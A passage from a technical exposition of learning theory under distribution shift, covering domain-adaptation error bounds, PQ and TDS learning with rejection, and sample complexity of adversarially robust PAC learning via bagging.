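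A joint error of zero is not sufficient for learning either. If the true threshold were 1.2, all training inputs would be passes, and the labels would give no information about where between 1 and 1.5 the threshold lies. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the total sample size needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a small class contains a perfect classifier for the test distribution and the two distributions are closely related. In some settings, though, most of that sample can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are easier to obtain.

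The theorem is also wasteful when no classifier in ℋ is very good. Suppose P = Q and the best classifier in the class has an error of 10%. Its joint error is 20%, so the bound on its test error is 30%, three times the true figure. Mansour and colleagues criticised this and proved an alternative. If f_P and f_Q are the best classifiers in ℋ for P and for Q, then

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(f_Q) + P(h ≠ f_P) + P(f_P ≠ f_Q) + d_ℋΔℋ(P, Q).

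When P = Q and h is the best classifier, this gives the correct 10%. Neither bound is always smaller, and the alternative still depends on test labels through R_Q(f_Q) and f_Q.

### Matching the inputs can raise the test error

Many algorithms try to reduce the discrepancy because it is the part of the bound that can be measured with unlabelled data. Mansour and colleagues reweight the training inputs so that they resemble the test inputs as closely as possible. When the inputs lie on a line, each training input's weight is the share of test inputs between it and the next training input. Reweighting can't remove the discrepancy caused by a region that contains test inputs but no training inputs. Stavropoulos adds that it can increase the joint error λ by an arbitrary amount without any visible sign, because λ depends on the weights too.

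Another family of algorithms learns a *representation* (a function g that turns each input into a list of features) and a classifier that works on those features. In domain-adversarial training, one network computes the features and a second network predicts from them whether an input came from P or Q. Training adjusts the first network to make these predictions less accurate while keeping the training error low. If this succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution under P and Q, and the discrepancy on them is zero.

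Zhao and colleagues built an example in which matching the feature distributions makes the test error as large as possible. Training inputs are uniform on [−1, 0] and should be flagged above −0.5. Test inputs are uniform on [1, 2] and should be flagged below 1.5. A classifier that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is right on both. The feature map g adds 1 to each training input and subtracts 1 from each test input, so both sets of features are uniform on [0, 1]. Training inputs should now be flagged when the feature is above 0.5, but test inputs when it is below 0.5. The training and test errors of any classifier on these features therefore add up to 100%, so one that is perfect in training is wrong on every test input.

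The theorem remains valid here. For the class of intervals and the perfect classifier, the original inputs have λ = 0 and a discrepancy of 0.5, which gives a bound of 50%. On the features, the discrepancy is 0 and λ is 1, so the bound is vacuous. Matching the inputs removed the discrepancy, which can be measured, but increased λ, which cannot be determined from unlabelled data. The mapping also destroyed information, since −0.7 and 1.3 have different labels but both become 0.3. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) focuses on this loss of information and uses a measure of it to bound the test error.

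A mismatch in class frequencies is enough to cause harm. If the features match exactly, the classifier flags the same share of inputs under P and Q. Suppose 10% of training inputs and 20% of test inputs should be flagged. The classifier's flagging rate must then be off by a total of at least 10 percentage points, and so its training and test errors add up to at least 10%. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also applies when the match is imperfect:

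R_P + R_Q ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²,

provided D_labels is at least D_features. Each D is a *Jensen–Shannon distance*, the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (in bits) of the two distributions from their equal mixture. For the same frequencies and a perfect match, this formula gives only 0.7%, so its value lies in its generality rather than its size.

They also ran domain-adversarial training on three collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose digit frequencies differ. Test accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then declined slowly, even as training accuracy kept improving. This fits the theorem, although the decline can't show that the differing frequencies were the only cause.

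### Bounds that estimate concept shift

Zhao and colleagues tried to replace λ with a direct measure of concept shift, the probability that the true rules under P and Q, now written f_P and f_Q, disagree. They take this probability under both P and Q and use the smaller value. They state the bound for any class, but it requires both true rules to belong to ℋ. For example, suppose ℋ contains only the classifier that flags every input and the one that flags none, and a single true rule passes every training input and flags every test input. The discrepancy and the concept shift are then both zero, so the stated bound for the classifier that flags nothing is 0, but its test error is 100%. When both rules belong to ℋ, λ is never larger than the replacement, because f_P and f_Q are candidates for f*. The replacement is easier to interpret but doesn't tighten that term.

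It also has no clear meaning where P and Q do not overlap, since the training distribution doesn't determine a rule for inputs it never produces. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, addressed this by comparing labels at nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They developed the same bound further in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026). Their method uses *optimal transport*, which pairs training inputs with test inputs so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. A small penalty term makes the pairing unique. The average distance, including the penalty, is the covariate shift S_cov. The concept shift S_cpt is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs. The bound on the expected loss is

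loss on Q ≤ loss on P + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_cpt,

where L_h limits how fast the classifier's output changes as its input moves, and L and L′ limit how fast the loss changes with the label and with the output.

The 2025 and 2026 versions both require labelled samples from P and Q to estimate S_cpt. The bound therefore can't replace λ for someone who has only unlabelled test inputs, and someone with test labels can measure the error directly. It is more useful for dividing a known loss of accuracy between the two kinds of shift. Even this needs care, because S_cpt can be positive when the rule linking input to label has not changed. In the threshold example, the true rule flags everything above 0.3, and it passes 30% of training inputs but no test inputs. Every possible pairing then gives S_cpt = 0.3.

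The bound also does not apply directly to a count of errors, because a classifier that jumps from pass to flag has no finite L_h, so the theorem covers a continuous score between 0 and 1 instead. If the loss is the distance between score and label, each mistake at a cut-off of 0.5 has a loss of at least 0.5, so the error probability is at most twice the expected loss. But the bound is useless when the score is steep. In the threshold example, S_cov is at least 0.5, and a score that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.2 has L_h = 5, so the covariate term alone is at least 2.5.

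Chen and Xia tested their estimated bounds on enzyme stability data, training on 60 enzyme families and predicting for 120 others. The bounds followed the measured errors closely. On PACS, a set of 9,991 images in several artistic styles, the bounds were looser but rose and fell with the test error. The bounds are estimates rather than limits with a stated confidence level, because the supporting theorems hold only above a sample size that depends on unknown features of the distributions.

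### Shift multiaccuracy

Stavropoulos leaves the joint error in place and removes a different term. In the standard guarantee, a well-trained h has a training error close to the best in ℋ, and that best-in-class error is added to λ and the discrepancy. His alternative compares h with every member of ℋ at once. The *multiaccuracy error* of h is

MA(h) = sup_{f in ℋ} [P(h ≠ f) − P(y ≠ f)],

the largest amount by which some f disagrees more with h than with the true labels y on training data. The *shift multiaccuracy error* measures the disagreement with h on test inputs instead:

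SMA(h) = sup_{f in ℋ} [Q(h ≠ f) − P(y ≠ f)].

Labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q are enough to estimate both. Stavropoulos proved two inequalities:

SMA(h) ≤ MA(h) + disc_h(P, Q),

R_Q(h) ≤ SMA(h) + λ.

The upper bound on SMA(h) holds because, for any f, the disagreement between f and h on Q exceeds their disagreement on P by at most the discrepancy, and their disagreement on P exceeds the training error of f by at most MA(h). For the lower bound, R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(f*) + Q(h ≠ f*), and by the definition of SMA, Q(h ≠ f*) is at most R_P(f*) + SMA(h). Since R_P(f*) + R_Q(f*) = λ, R_Q(h) is at most λ + SMA(h).

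MA(h) is at most R_P(h) for every classifier h, so this bound is never worse than the standard one. It can be better even without special training, because it subtracts the training error of each f. In the threshold example, the threshold at 1.5 disagrees with the detector on all test inputs but is wrong on 70% of training inputs, so SMA is 0.30 and the bound on test error falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

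To remove the best-in-class error altogether, training has to make MA(h) negligible. Existing algorithms can do this by repeatedly calling an ordinary agnostic learner, but they generally produce a *randomized* classifier, whose predictions are partly random. A classifier with a better guarantee can also be less accurate. Suppose P = Q and ℋ contains only a classifier f with 10% error and its opposite. The bound for f is 10% + 20% = 30%. A classifier that follows f with probability 90% and reverses it otherwise has a multiaccuracy error of zero and a bound of 20%, but its true error is 18%, compared with 10% for f.

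The joint error λ remains in the bound because SMA does not depend on the test labels. In the example of odd and even numbers, SMA is the same whether or not the rule reverses on odd numbers, but any classifier's test errors under the two rules add up to 100%. A bound calculated from the same data without λ would therefore have to be at least 50% to hold under both rules.

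## Proofs for learners that may refuse to answer

In the example of odd and even numbers, no learner that has to label every input can guarantee a test error below 50%. A learner that may refuse can avoid those errors by refusing to label the odd numbers. Theorists have used refusal to prove error bounds that hold for every distribution of test inputs. In some of these proofs, the learner can refuse single inputs, and in others it can refuse an entire test set.

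### Refusing single inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced *PQ learning*. The learner receives m labelled examples from P and m unlabelled inputs from Q, and one true rule f in the class ℋ labels both. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will use h, and it rejects everything outside S. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result must satisfy

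Pr_P[x outside S] + Pr_Q[x in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

for every P, every Q and every f in ℋ.

The first term limits rejections under P because no general limit on rejections under Q is possible. Suppose the detector in the running example learned from English messages, but test messages may also be in other languages. A rule that rejects every message in another language rejects nothing under P. If the English messages still follow P, the test error is at most 1.2%, whatever the mix of languages. If all the test messages are in Finnish, the rule rejects them all and still satisfies the guarantee.

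The learner is certain to reject fewer inputs only where Q overlaps with P. Its rejection rate under Q exceeds its rate under P by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The second term counts errors as a share of all test inputs, including the rejected ones. If the learner answers only a tenth of the test inputs, a limit of 5% therefore allows half of its answers to be wrong.

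The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs because an opponent who finds one input that it answers wrongly can submit that input repeatedly. Suppose ℋ contains the intervals on a line, each of which flags everything between two endpoints, and all the training examples are labelled as passes. The true interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. A learner that sees the test inputs can refuse to answer in each gap that contains more than k of them and pass everything else, which leaves at most k errors. Without the test inputs, it can't tell in which gaps it should refuse.

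### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues gave an algorithm, Rejectron, that does this for any class of finite VC dimension d:

1. Choose the h in ℋ that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. In the realizable case it makes none.
2. Find the c in ℋ with the highest score. The score is the share of test inputs that are still in S and on which c disagrees with h, minus Λ times the share of training inputs on which they disagree. The weight Λ is m + 1.
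3. If the score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

With Λ = m + 1, a single disagreement on a training input outweighs any number of disagreements on test inputs, so c always matches h on the training inputs. An ordinary learning algorithm can carry out step 2 by minimising errors on an artificial dataset that contains each training input Λ times with the label from h, and each remaining test input once with the opposite of h's label.

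Suppose again that P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [0.5, 1.5], and that the true rule flags only inputs between 0.3 and 1. A detector with a single threshold was wrong on half of the test inputs. Let ℋ be the intervals, and suppose h flags everything from 0.3 to 1.5. The interval from 0.3 to 1 fits the training data equally well and disagrees with h on half of the test inputs, so Rejectron rejects everything above 1. In the next round no c has a high score, so the algorithm stops. It has rejected half of the test inputs and labels the rest correctly.

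The error bound holds because f is itself a candidate in step 2. Since f matches h on the training inputs, its score equals the share of test inputs that h accepts and mislabels. When the algorithm stops, no score exceeds ε, so this share is at most ε. This part of the proof uses no probability and holds for any list of test inputs.

For rejections under P, note that each round removes more than ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The set S therefore depends on h and at most 1/ε other classifiers, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how many such sets can differ on a sample. S contains every training input. By the ghost-sample argument, it probably also contains most of m fresh inputs from P. The share it leaves out is at most

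(1/m) × [ (2d/ε) log₂(2m) + log₂(1/δ) ].

A smaller ε thus permits more rejections. Both rates are at most ε* if the algorithm runs with

ε* = √( 2d log₂(2m)/m ) + log₂(1/δ)/m.

For d = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 5%, this is 5.4%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 400,000 labelled and 400,000 unlabelled inputs. These figures apply only to the batch of test inputs given to the algorithm. For future draws from Q, the corresponding theorem gives bounds of 18.7% on errors and 9.4% on rejections under P at m = 10,000.

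The bound shrinks as √(d/m), more slowly than the d/m rate of realizable learning without shift. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this slower rate is unavoidable when Q is arbitrary. For some classes, the error rate plus the rejection rate is on average at least a constant times √(d/m), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

The batch theorem also covers an opponent who knows h, the training data and the algorithm, and who may replace any number of test inputs with anything. The algorithm chooses S after the opponent has acted, and at most 5.4% of the batch can be inputs that the opponent left alone and the algorithm rejected. An opponent who acts after S is fixed can look for a mistake inside S and repeat it, so the operator has to run the algorithm again on each new batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a daily run for an offensive-image detector, which would flag suspicious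 images for later inspection.

A simplified version of the method, tested on handwritten letters, trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects inputs that look too much like test inputs. In one test set, half of the images were near-copies of a few letters that the letter classifier had got wrong, each with one pixel slightly changed. The simplified version made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that decides what to reject without seeing the test inputs, misclassified the copies.

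### When no classifier in the class is perfect

Refusal works less well if no member of ℋ is always right. Suppose some f in ℋ has error at most η on both P and Q, and the learner knows η. A disagreement on a training input may now be due to a wrong label, so Λ has to be smaller. Apart from sampling error, the proof bounds the test error by 2Λη + η and the rejection rate under P by 2/Λ. Setting Λ = 1/√η balances the two bounds and makes both roughly proportional to √η instead of η.

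With η = 1%, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues bounds the test error by 30% and the rejection rate by 57%, even with unlimited data. Without shift, an agnostic learner's error would approach 1%. Better proofs might improve the constants but not the square root, because for one class of VC dimension 1, every learner has cases in which its error and rejection rates sum to at least √(η/8) on average, or 3.5% here.

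### Refusing the whole test set

Rejectron relies on a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on arbitrary data, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for guarantees that a computer can deliver quickly. In their model, *TDS learning*, the learner receives the same data but either returns a classifier for all inputs or rejects the test set as a whole. It must have two properties, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

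- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, its classifier has a test error of at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, the learner accepts.

Soundness must hold for every distribution of test inputs, provided a single rule in ℋ labels both training and test data. In the agnostic case, the limit becomes a constant times the joint error λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence of this kind on λ is unavoidable.

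A learner could meet both conditions by estimating the discrepancy and accepting when it is small, but the known algorithms for this take exponential time even for *halfspaces*, the classifiers that flag everything on one side of a flat boundary. Klivans and colleagues instead compare the *moments* of the test data with those of P. A moment of degree k is the average of a product of k features, with repeats allowed, so the average of x₁²x₃ has degree 3. The learner rejects if any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably. Otherwise it fits a polynomial p to the training labels, coded as +1 and −1, and uses the sign of p as its classifier.

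The proof requires two polynomials of degree k that enclose the true rule, p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up, with a small mean squared gap under P. For every input,

(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p_down)² + 2(p_up − p_down)².

When the sign of p is wrong, (p − f)² is at least 1, so the test error is at most the average of (p − f)² under Q. This square is a polynomial of degree 2k. If the moments match up to that degree, its average under Q is nearly the same as under P, where it is small because p fits the training labels well.

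For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, this method needs a degree of roughly 1/ε², so with r features the running time grows as r to about that power, which is infeasible at ε = 10%. Klivans and colleagues reduced the exponent to a multiple of log(1/ε) by treating two cases separately. If both labels occur in the training sample, the learner can locate the boundary precisely enough that only inputs very close to it remain in doubt, and it checks that few test inputs lie there. If all the training labels are the same, the boundary must be far from the centre of the data. The learner then gives every input that label and uses moments to check that few test inputs lie far out in any direction.

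For example, suppose the boundary is 4 standard deviations from the centre. Matching means and variances limits the share of test inputs beyond it to 5.9%. Matching fourth moments as well lowers the limit to 1.2%, while the share under an exact Gaussian is 0.003%. Checking moments even up to degree 4 takes a lot of computation in high dimension, since 100 features have about 4.6 million of them. For some richer classes, no fast method exists. For example, any TDS learner for convex sets with Gaussian training inputs needs time exponential in r, although ordinary learning is considerably faster.

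Completeness only requires a TDS learner to accept when the distribution has not changed, so the learner could reject after every detectable shift, including harmless ones. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with *universal* learners, which must also accept a broad family of other test distributions. For intersections of halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, this family includes distributions with several peaks or heavy tails, as long as they are neither too spread out nor too concentrated near any boundary.

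Their method uses a *localized* discrepancy, which compares h only with classifiers close to it. In the earlier threshold example, restricting the comparison to thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4 reduces the discrepancy from 0.35 to 0, and the bound on test error falls from 40% to 5%.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended TDS learning to networks that predict a number. Write L_P and L_Q for the root-mean-square prediction error under P and Q. If the learner accepts, then

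L_Q(h) ≤ min_f L_P(f) + min_f [L_P(f) + L_Q(f)] + ε,

where both minima run over the networks in the class and the second is the joint error in its regression form. For a detector with labels 0 and 1 and a cut-off of 0.5, the error probability is at most 4L_Q², or 4% when L_Q is 0.1, because each mistake has a squared error of at least 0.25.

The method compares the training and test samples through a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, so it doesn't have to list every moment. It runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of smooth, S-shaped units. The training inputs must be bounded, and rare inputs must not dominate the averages of polynomials. For deeper networks with more general units, the running time grows exponentially in 1/ε. The theorem also needs a mild limit on the size of the test labels, because a few enormous labels could dominate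 L_Q and be undetectable from the unlabelled inputs. Labels of 0 and 1 always satisfy this limit.

### Guarantees for each answer

PQ and TDS learning bound an average error, so any particular answer may still be wrong. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, studied learners that guarantee that each answer is correct. Their learner considers every classifier in ℋ that makes no errors on the training examples, a set known as the *version space*, and answers only where they all agree. If the true rule is in ℋ, it is also in the version space, so every answer is correct. The argument does not depend on Q or on an opponent, and it needs no unlabelled test inputs.

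The learner also reports a *reliability radius*. Suppose ℋ is the class of thresholds, the highest training input labelled "pass" is 0.29 and the lowest labelled "flag" is 0.31. Every threshold consistent with the training data then lies between 0.29 and 0.31. The learner labels an input of 0.40 "flag" and reports a radius of 0.09. If an opponent moved the input there from less than 0.09 away, the original was above 0.31, so its correct label was also "flag". Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner with this guarantee can report a larger radius for any input.

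Such certainty can require far more refusals than PQ learning. In the example of intervals with only passes in training, for any new input, some interval consistent with the training data flags it, so the learner must refuse everything except the training inputs. Rejectron would refuse only inputs in the gaps where many test inputs cluster. Certainty can be difficult to achieve even without shift. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Kivinen showing that, for rectangles and uniformly distributed inputs, a learner that makes no errors and seldom refuses needs an exponential number of examples.

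Under shift, the learner answers more often when more of Q falls where the consistent classifiers agree. Balcan and colleagues proved bounds on this share for linear classifiers when P and Q both belong to certain families of single-peaked distributions, and for classifiers with smooth boundaries when both distributions are smooth. These bounds require assumptions about Q, but the correctness of the learner's answers does not depend on them.

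### Turning one kind of refusal into the other

Klivans and colleagues showed in 2024 that a PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner. The TDS learner accepts the test set if the PQ learner rejects few of its inputs, and it adds the rejected share to the error limit. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved a converse in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026): any TDS learner that works for every P can be turned into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in running time. This direction seems harder because a verdict on a whole test set doesn't reveal which inputs caused it.

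If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier can answer every input, and if it rejects, it has in effect distinguished the two distributions. Suppose it accepts with probability 99% when its m test inputs come from P, and 49% when they come from Q. Replacing the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time lowers the acceptance probability by 50 percentage points in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by 50/m points or more. Fixing the other m − 1 inputs at suitable values turns the learner into a test of a single input, which accepts inputs from P slightly more often than inputs from Q.

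*Boosting*, a standard way to combine many weak tests into a strong one, does not work here in its usual form. It reweights the data after each round, and the TDS learner might accept the reweighted data and return a classifier that is accurate only for them. The 2026 proof instead uses the weak tests to divide the inputs into regions and runs the TDS learner again within each. If the learner accepts in a region, its classifier is used to label the inputs there. Rejecting a region that P almost never reaches adds little to the rejection rate under P, and wrong labels in a region that Q almost never reaches add little to the error under Q. The construction is only of theoretical value because it has at least m² log(1/ε) levels of tests, which is over 100 million for m = 10,000.

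Because of the equivalence, known hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. As Klivans, Patel and colleagues recount, Kalai and Kanade proved in 2021 that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to *reliable agnostic learning*, in which the classifier must almost entirely avoid one of the two kinds of error. TDS learning of halfspaces for every P is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of even two halfspaces, and a gap between the two classes of inputs does not remove the difficulty. This evidence concerns computing time rather than the amount of data, since Rejectron's sample sizes are modest. Fast TDS learning of halfspaces therefore probably requires an assumption about P, such as that it is Gaussian.

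Klivans, Patel and colleagues also found a way around this barrier. Their learner may request the true label of any input it constructs, but only before it receives the test inputs. For a halfspace through the origin, it requests labels (+1 or −1) for random Gaussian inputs, multiplies each input by its label and averages the results. The average points almost exactly along w, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If this estimate of w is within γ/3 of w, the sign of its inner product with an input of length 1 is the correct label whenever that product is at least 2γ/3 in size. The learner answers only on those inputs. It then changes coordinates to move some of the remaining training inputs away from the boundary, and repeats the procedure until it covers nearly all of them.

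This learner runs in polynomial time for every P and Q, and with high probability every answer it gives is correct. But with the constants in the proof, it could need over a trillion labels for 100 features and ε = 1%. Someone must also be able to label artificial inputs, which may not resemble any real message or photograph.

### What the learner must still assume

All these guarantees depend on the choice of ℋ. In the example of odd and even numbers, if ℋ is the class of thresholds, those that fit the training labels agree on almost every test input, so Rejectron would accept those inputs. Nearly every answer is then wrong if the true rule reverses on odd numbers. Adding the reversed rule to ℋ makes Rejectron reject nearly all the odd numbers. A larger class is therefore safer but leads to more refusals, and we cannot tell from unlabelled data whether it is large enough. The assumption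 that one rule in ℋ fits both training and test data also rules out most concept shift. Stavropoulos's shift multiaccuracy, which never refuses, has to assume a small joint error for the same reason.

PQ and TDS learning also need a sample of test inputs before they answer. That may suit a hospital, but a payment system must decide about each transaction within seconds. A person or another system must also handle the rejected inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that refusals may fall mostly on groups that are rare in the training data. Their example is classifying gender from photographs of faces, where commercial systems had been highly inaccurate for people with darker skin. In such cases they advise against PQ learning and recommend collecting more diverse training data, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

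## Proofs about perturbed inputs from the training distribution

A learner that may refuse to label inputs can handle an opponent who submits any input, but it first needs a sample of the test inputs and may decline to label most of them. If the opponent can only replace an input x from P with a member of the perturbation set U(x), a developer who knows U can prepare for every permitted replacement before the classifier is deployed. The learner then doesn't need a sample of the test inputs, and the classifier can label every input. Proofs in this setting bound the robust error.

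### Robust training

*Robust empirical risk minimization*, or robust training for short, picks the classifier in ℋ with the fewest robust errors on the training examples. A classifier makes a robust error on an example if it mislabels any member of U(x). *Adversarial training*, a common defence for neural networks, approximates robust training. An attack algorithm searches for a damaging alteration of each training input, and the next training step adjusts the network to label the altered input correctly.

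If U(x) never has more than k members, the VC argument needs only a small change. The ghost-sample proof counted the ways ℋ can label 2m inputs, and it must now count the ways ℋ can label all 2mk versions of them, so the term ln(2m/d) in the uniform bound becomes ln(2mk/d). For a class of dimension 1 and 10,000 examples, allowing 17 versions of each input raises the added term from 3.9 to 4.3 percentage points. But a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 brightness values, and if the opponent may move each by up to 8 levels in either direction, k is 17^3072 and the added term is 93 percentage points.

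This count does not use any structure in ℋ and U, but even a proof that did could not, in general, remove the dependence on k for robust training on its own.

### A class of dimension one that defeats robust training

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. Their construction uses 3m inputs that should all be flagged and whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in the class flags every original input and every altered version, except that it passes one altered version of each of m inputs. No two classifiers pass the same altered version. The VC dimension is therefore at most 1, because labeling two versions in all four ways would require one classifier that passes both and another that passes only the first, and both would then pass the first version.

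Let P be uniform on the 2m inputs for which one particular classifier has no exceptions, so that classifier has a robust error of zero. A learner with m examples can rule out every classifier that has an exception at an input it has seen. But it cannot tell which of the unseen inputs P can produce, and P can produce at least half of them. Whichever classifier it picks has m exceptions, and on average at least m/2 of them fall on the 2m inputs that P can produce, so the expected robust error is at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues state the result as a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They joined such classes for every m into a single class of dimension 1 for which no sample size is enough. An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem, because the chosen classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

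The argument applies to every *proper* learner, meaning one whose output always belongs to ℋ. An *improper* learner can succeed easily here by outputting a majority vote among any three of these classifiers, which is not in ℋ. The vote flags every version of every input, because at most one of the three misses any given version.

Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every U. In the realizable case, where some classifier in ℋ has zero robust error, their learner needs roughly d × d*/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach a robust error of ε. Here d* is the *dual VC dimension*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers whose answers can form every possible pattern as the input varies. For some classes d* is 2^(d+1) − 1, so the guarantee could require exponentially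 many examples in d.

### The rate of ordinary learning

Two preprints removed the factor d* in the late summer of 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, published first, in August. In September Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) followed with *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, which reaches the same realizable result independently and by a different proof. The number of examples they need is at most a constant times

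(d + ln(1/δ))/ε,

whatever U is. Ordinary learning already requires this many for some distributions, and it is the special case in which U(x) contains only x, so no learner can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor. Other mathematicians have had little time to check either preprint, but the central argument of Hanneke and Shaeiri is short enough to follow in full.

Both learners use *bagging*: they train many classifiers on different parts of the sample and take a majority vote. Montasser explains that, for almost every input, a single robustly trained classifier may mislabel some version close to it. But classifiers trained on different samples tend to mislabel different versions, and to fool the vote, an opponent must find one version z that fools at least half of them. Montasser proved that, for a random input, even the worst z fools only a small share of the classifiers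 on average.

### Binomial bagging and its proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner, *binomial bagging*, applies robust training to each of the 2^m subsets of the m training examples, then labels each input by majority vote among the resulting classifiers. The name comes from an equivalent description in which a fair coin flip for each example determines whether it is kept.

The proof bounds how often the vote errs on an example it has not seen. It starts with m examples on which some classifier in ℋ makes no robust errors. It leaves out each example i in turn, applies binomial bagging to the rest, and checks whether the resulting vote mislabels some version z_i in U(x_i). The number q of examples for which this happens is at most 60d, for the following reasons.

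1. For each of the q examples, the vote was wrong, so at least half of the subsets that omit the example lead to a classifier that mislabels z_i. Those make up at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier therefore mislabels at least q/4 of the q chosen versions. None can mislabel more than q, so at least one subset in 16 must lead to q/5 errors or more.
2. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, classifiers in ℋ can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on the q versions, if q is at least d. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
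3. A classifier trained on a subset that includes example i labels every member of U(x_i) correctly, including z_i. A subset that leads to the pattern must therefore omit every example whose version the pattern has wrong. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets omit that many given examples.

Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side eventually grows much faster than the right. When d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, and for larger d it fails in the same way at q = 60d.

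The examples are independent draws from P, so each is equally likely to be among the 60d or fewer errors. A vote trained on m − 1 examples therefore has an expected robust error of at most 60d/m, which is 0.6% when d = 1 and m = 10,000.

The expected error can be small even if the error is large on an occasional training sample. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri run binomial bagging on the first quarter of the sample, then repeat it with one more example added each time, up to nearly the whole sample. They then take a second majority vote, among the resulting classifiers. If this vote is wrong on some perturbed version of an input, at least half of the classifiers are wrong on that version, so the vote's robust error is at most twice their average robust error.

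The agnostic case needs another change because rounding each vote to yes or no discards how close it was. The learner instead averages the vote shares over initial parts of the sample, ranging in length from one third to two thirds of the sample. It uses the remaining third to choose the share at which to start flagging. If R* is the lowest robust error of any classifier in ℋ, the resulting classifier's robust error satisfies the optimal agnostic bound of Mathiasen and colleagues with R* in place of L*, though the constants may differ. Montasser's agnostic bound is weaker by logarithmic factors.

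### What it would take to use the theorem

With the constant in the proof, the bound guarantees an expected robust error of 1% for a class of dimension 1,000 if there are about 6 million examples. With 10,000 examples, the bound is vacuous for d ≥ 167. Neural networks have far larger dimensions. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) reports the best known upper bounds on the VC dimension of several small networks in millions, and at d = 1 million the same calculation gives 6 billion examples. Networks often do much better on ordinary inputs than their VC dimension would suggest, so these figures don't show that they need this much data. The theorem compares robust with ordinary learning in the worst case over distributions, where the opponent adds at most a constant factor.

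Computation is a harder obstacle, because exact binomial bagging on 10,000 examples would require 2^10,000 rounds of training. Random subsets are a practical substitute, and both preprints show that a number proportional to d*, plus a logarithmic term, is enough. For classifiers with a flat boundary, d* is about as small as d. But Montasser also proved that the dependence on d* can be unavoidable for learners that access ℋ only through robust training. For each d there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 (about 2 million at d = 20) on which any such learner that trains fewer than d* times has a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, however much data it has.

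The proof also requires the classifier trained in each round to be right on every member of U(x_i), because step 3 relies on this. Adversarial training only ensures that an attack algorithm found no error there. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that combining adversarially trained networks in this way might improve their robustness, but leave the question open.

The learner must know U while it trains. A classifier trained against small changes in brightness has no guarantee against an opponent who rotates the picture. Adding rotations to U restores the guarantee but may raise R*, because two inputs with different labels may then share a perturbed version, which no classifier can label correctly for both. If R* is 40%, the agnostic bound cannot fall below 40%, however many examples the learner has. The later proofs of unavoidable error cover problems where R* is high for every classifier.

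### When robustness needs more data

A well-known earlier result seems to contradict the new theorem. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their main model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of r features equals y times a fixed value plus Gaussian noise. The fixed values are typically of size 1, and the learner doesn't know them. The standard deviation of the noise can be as large as a constant times r^(1/4), and the opponent can change every feature by up to a fixed amount.

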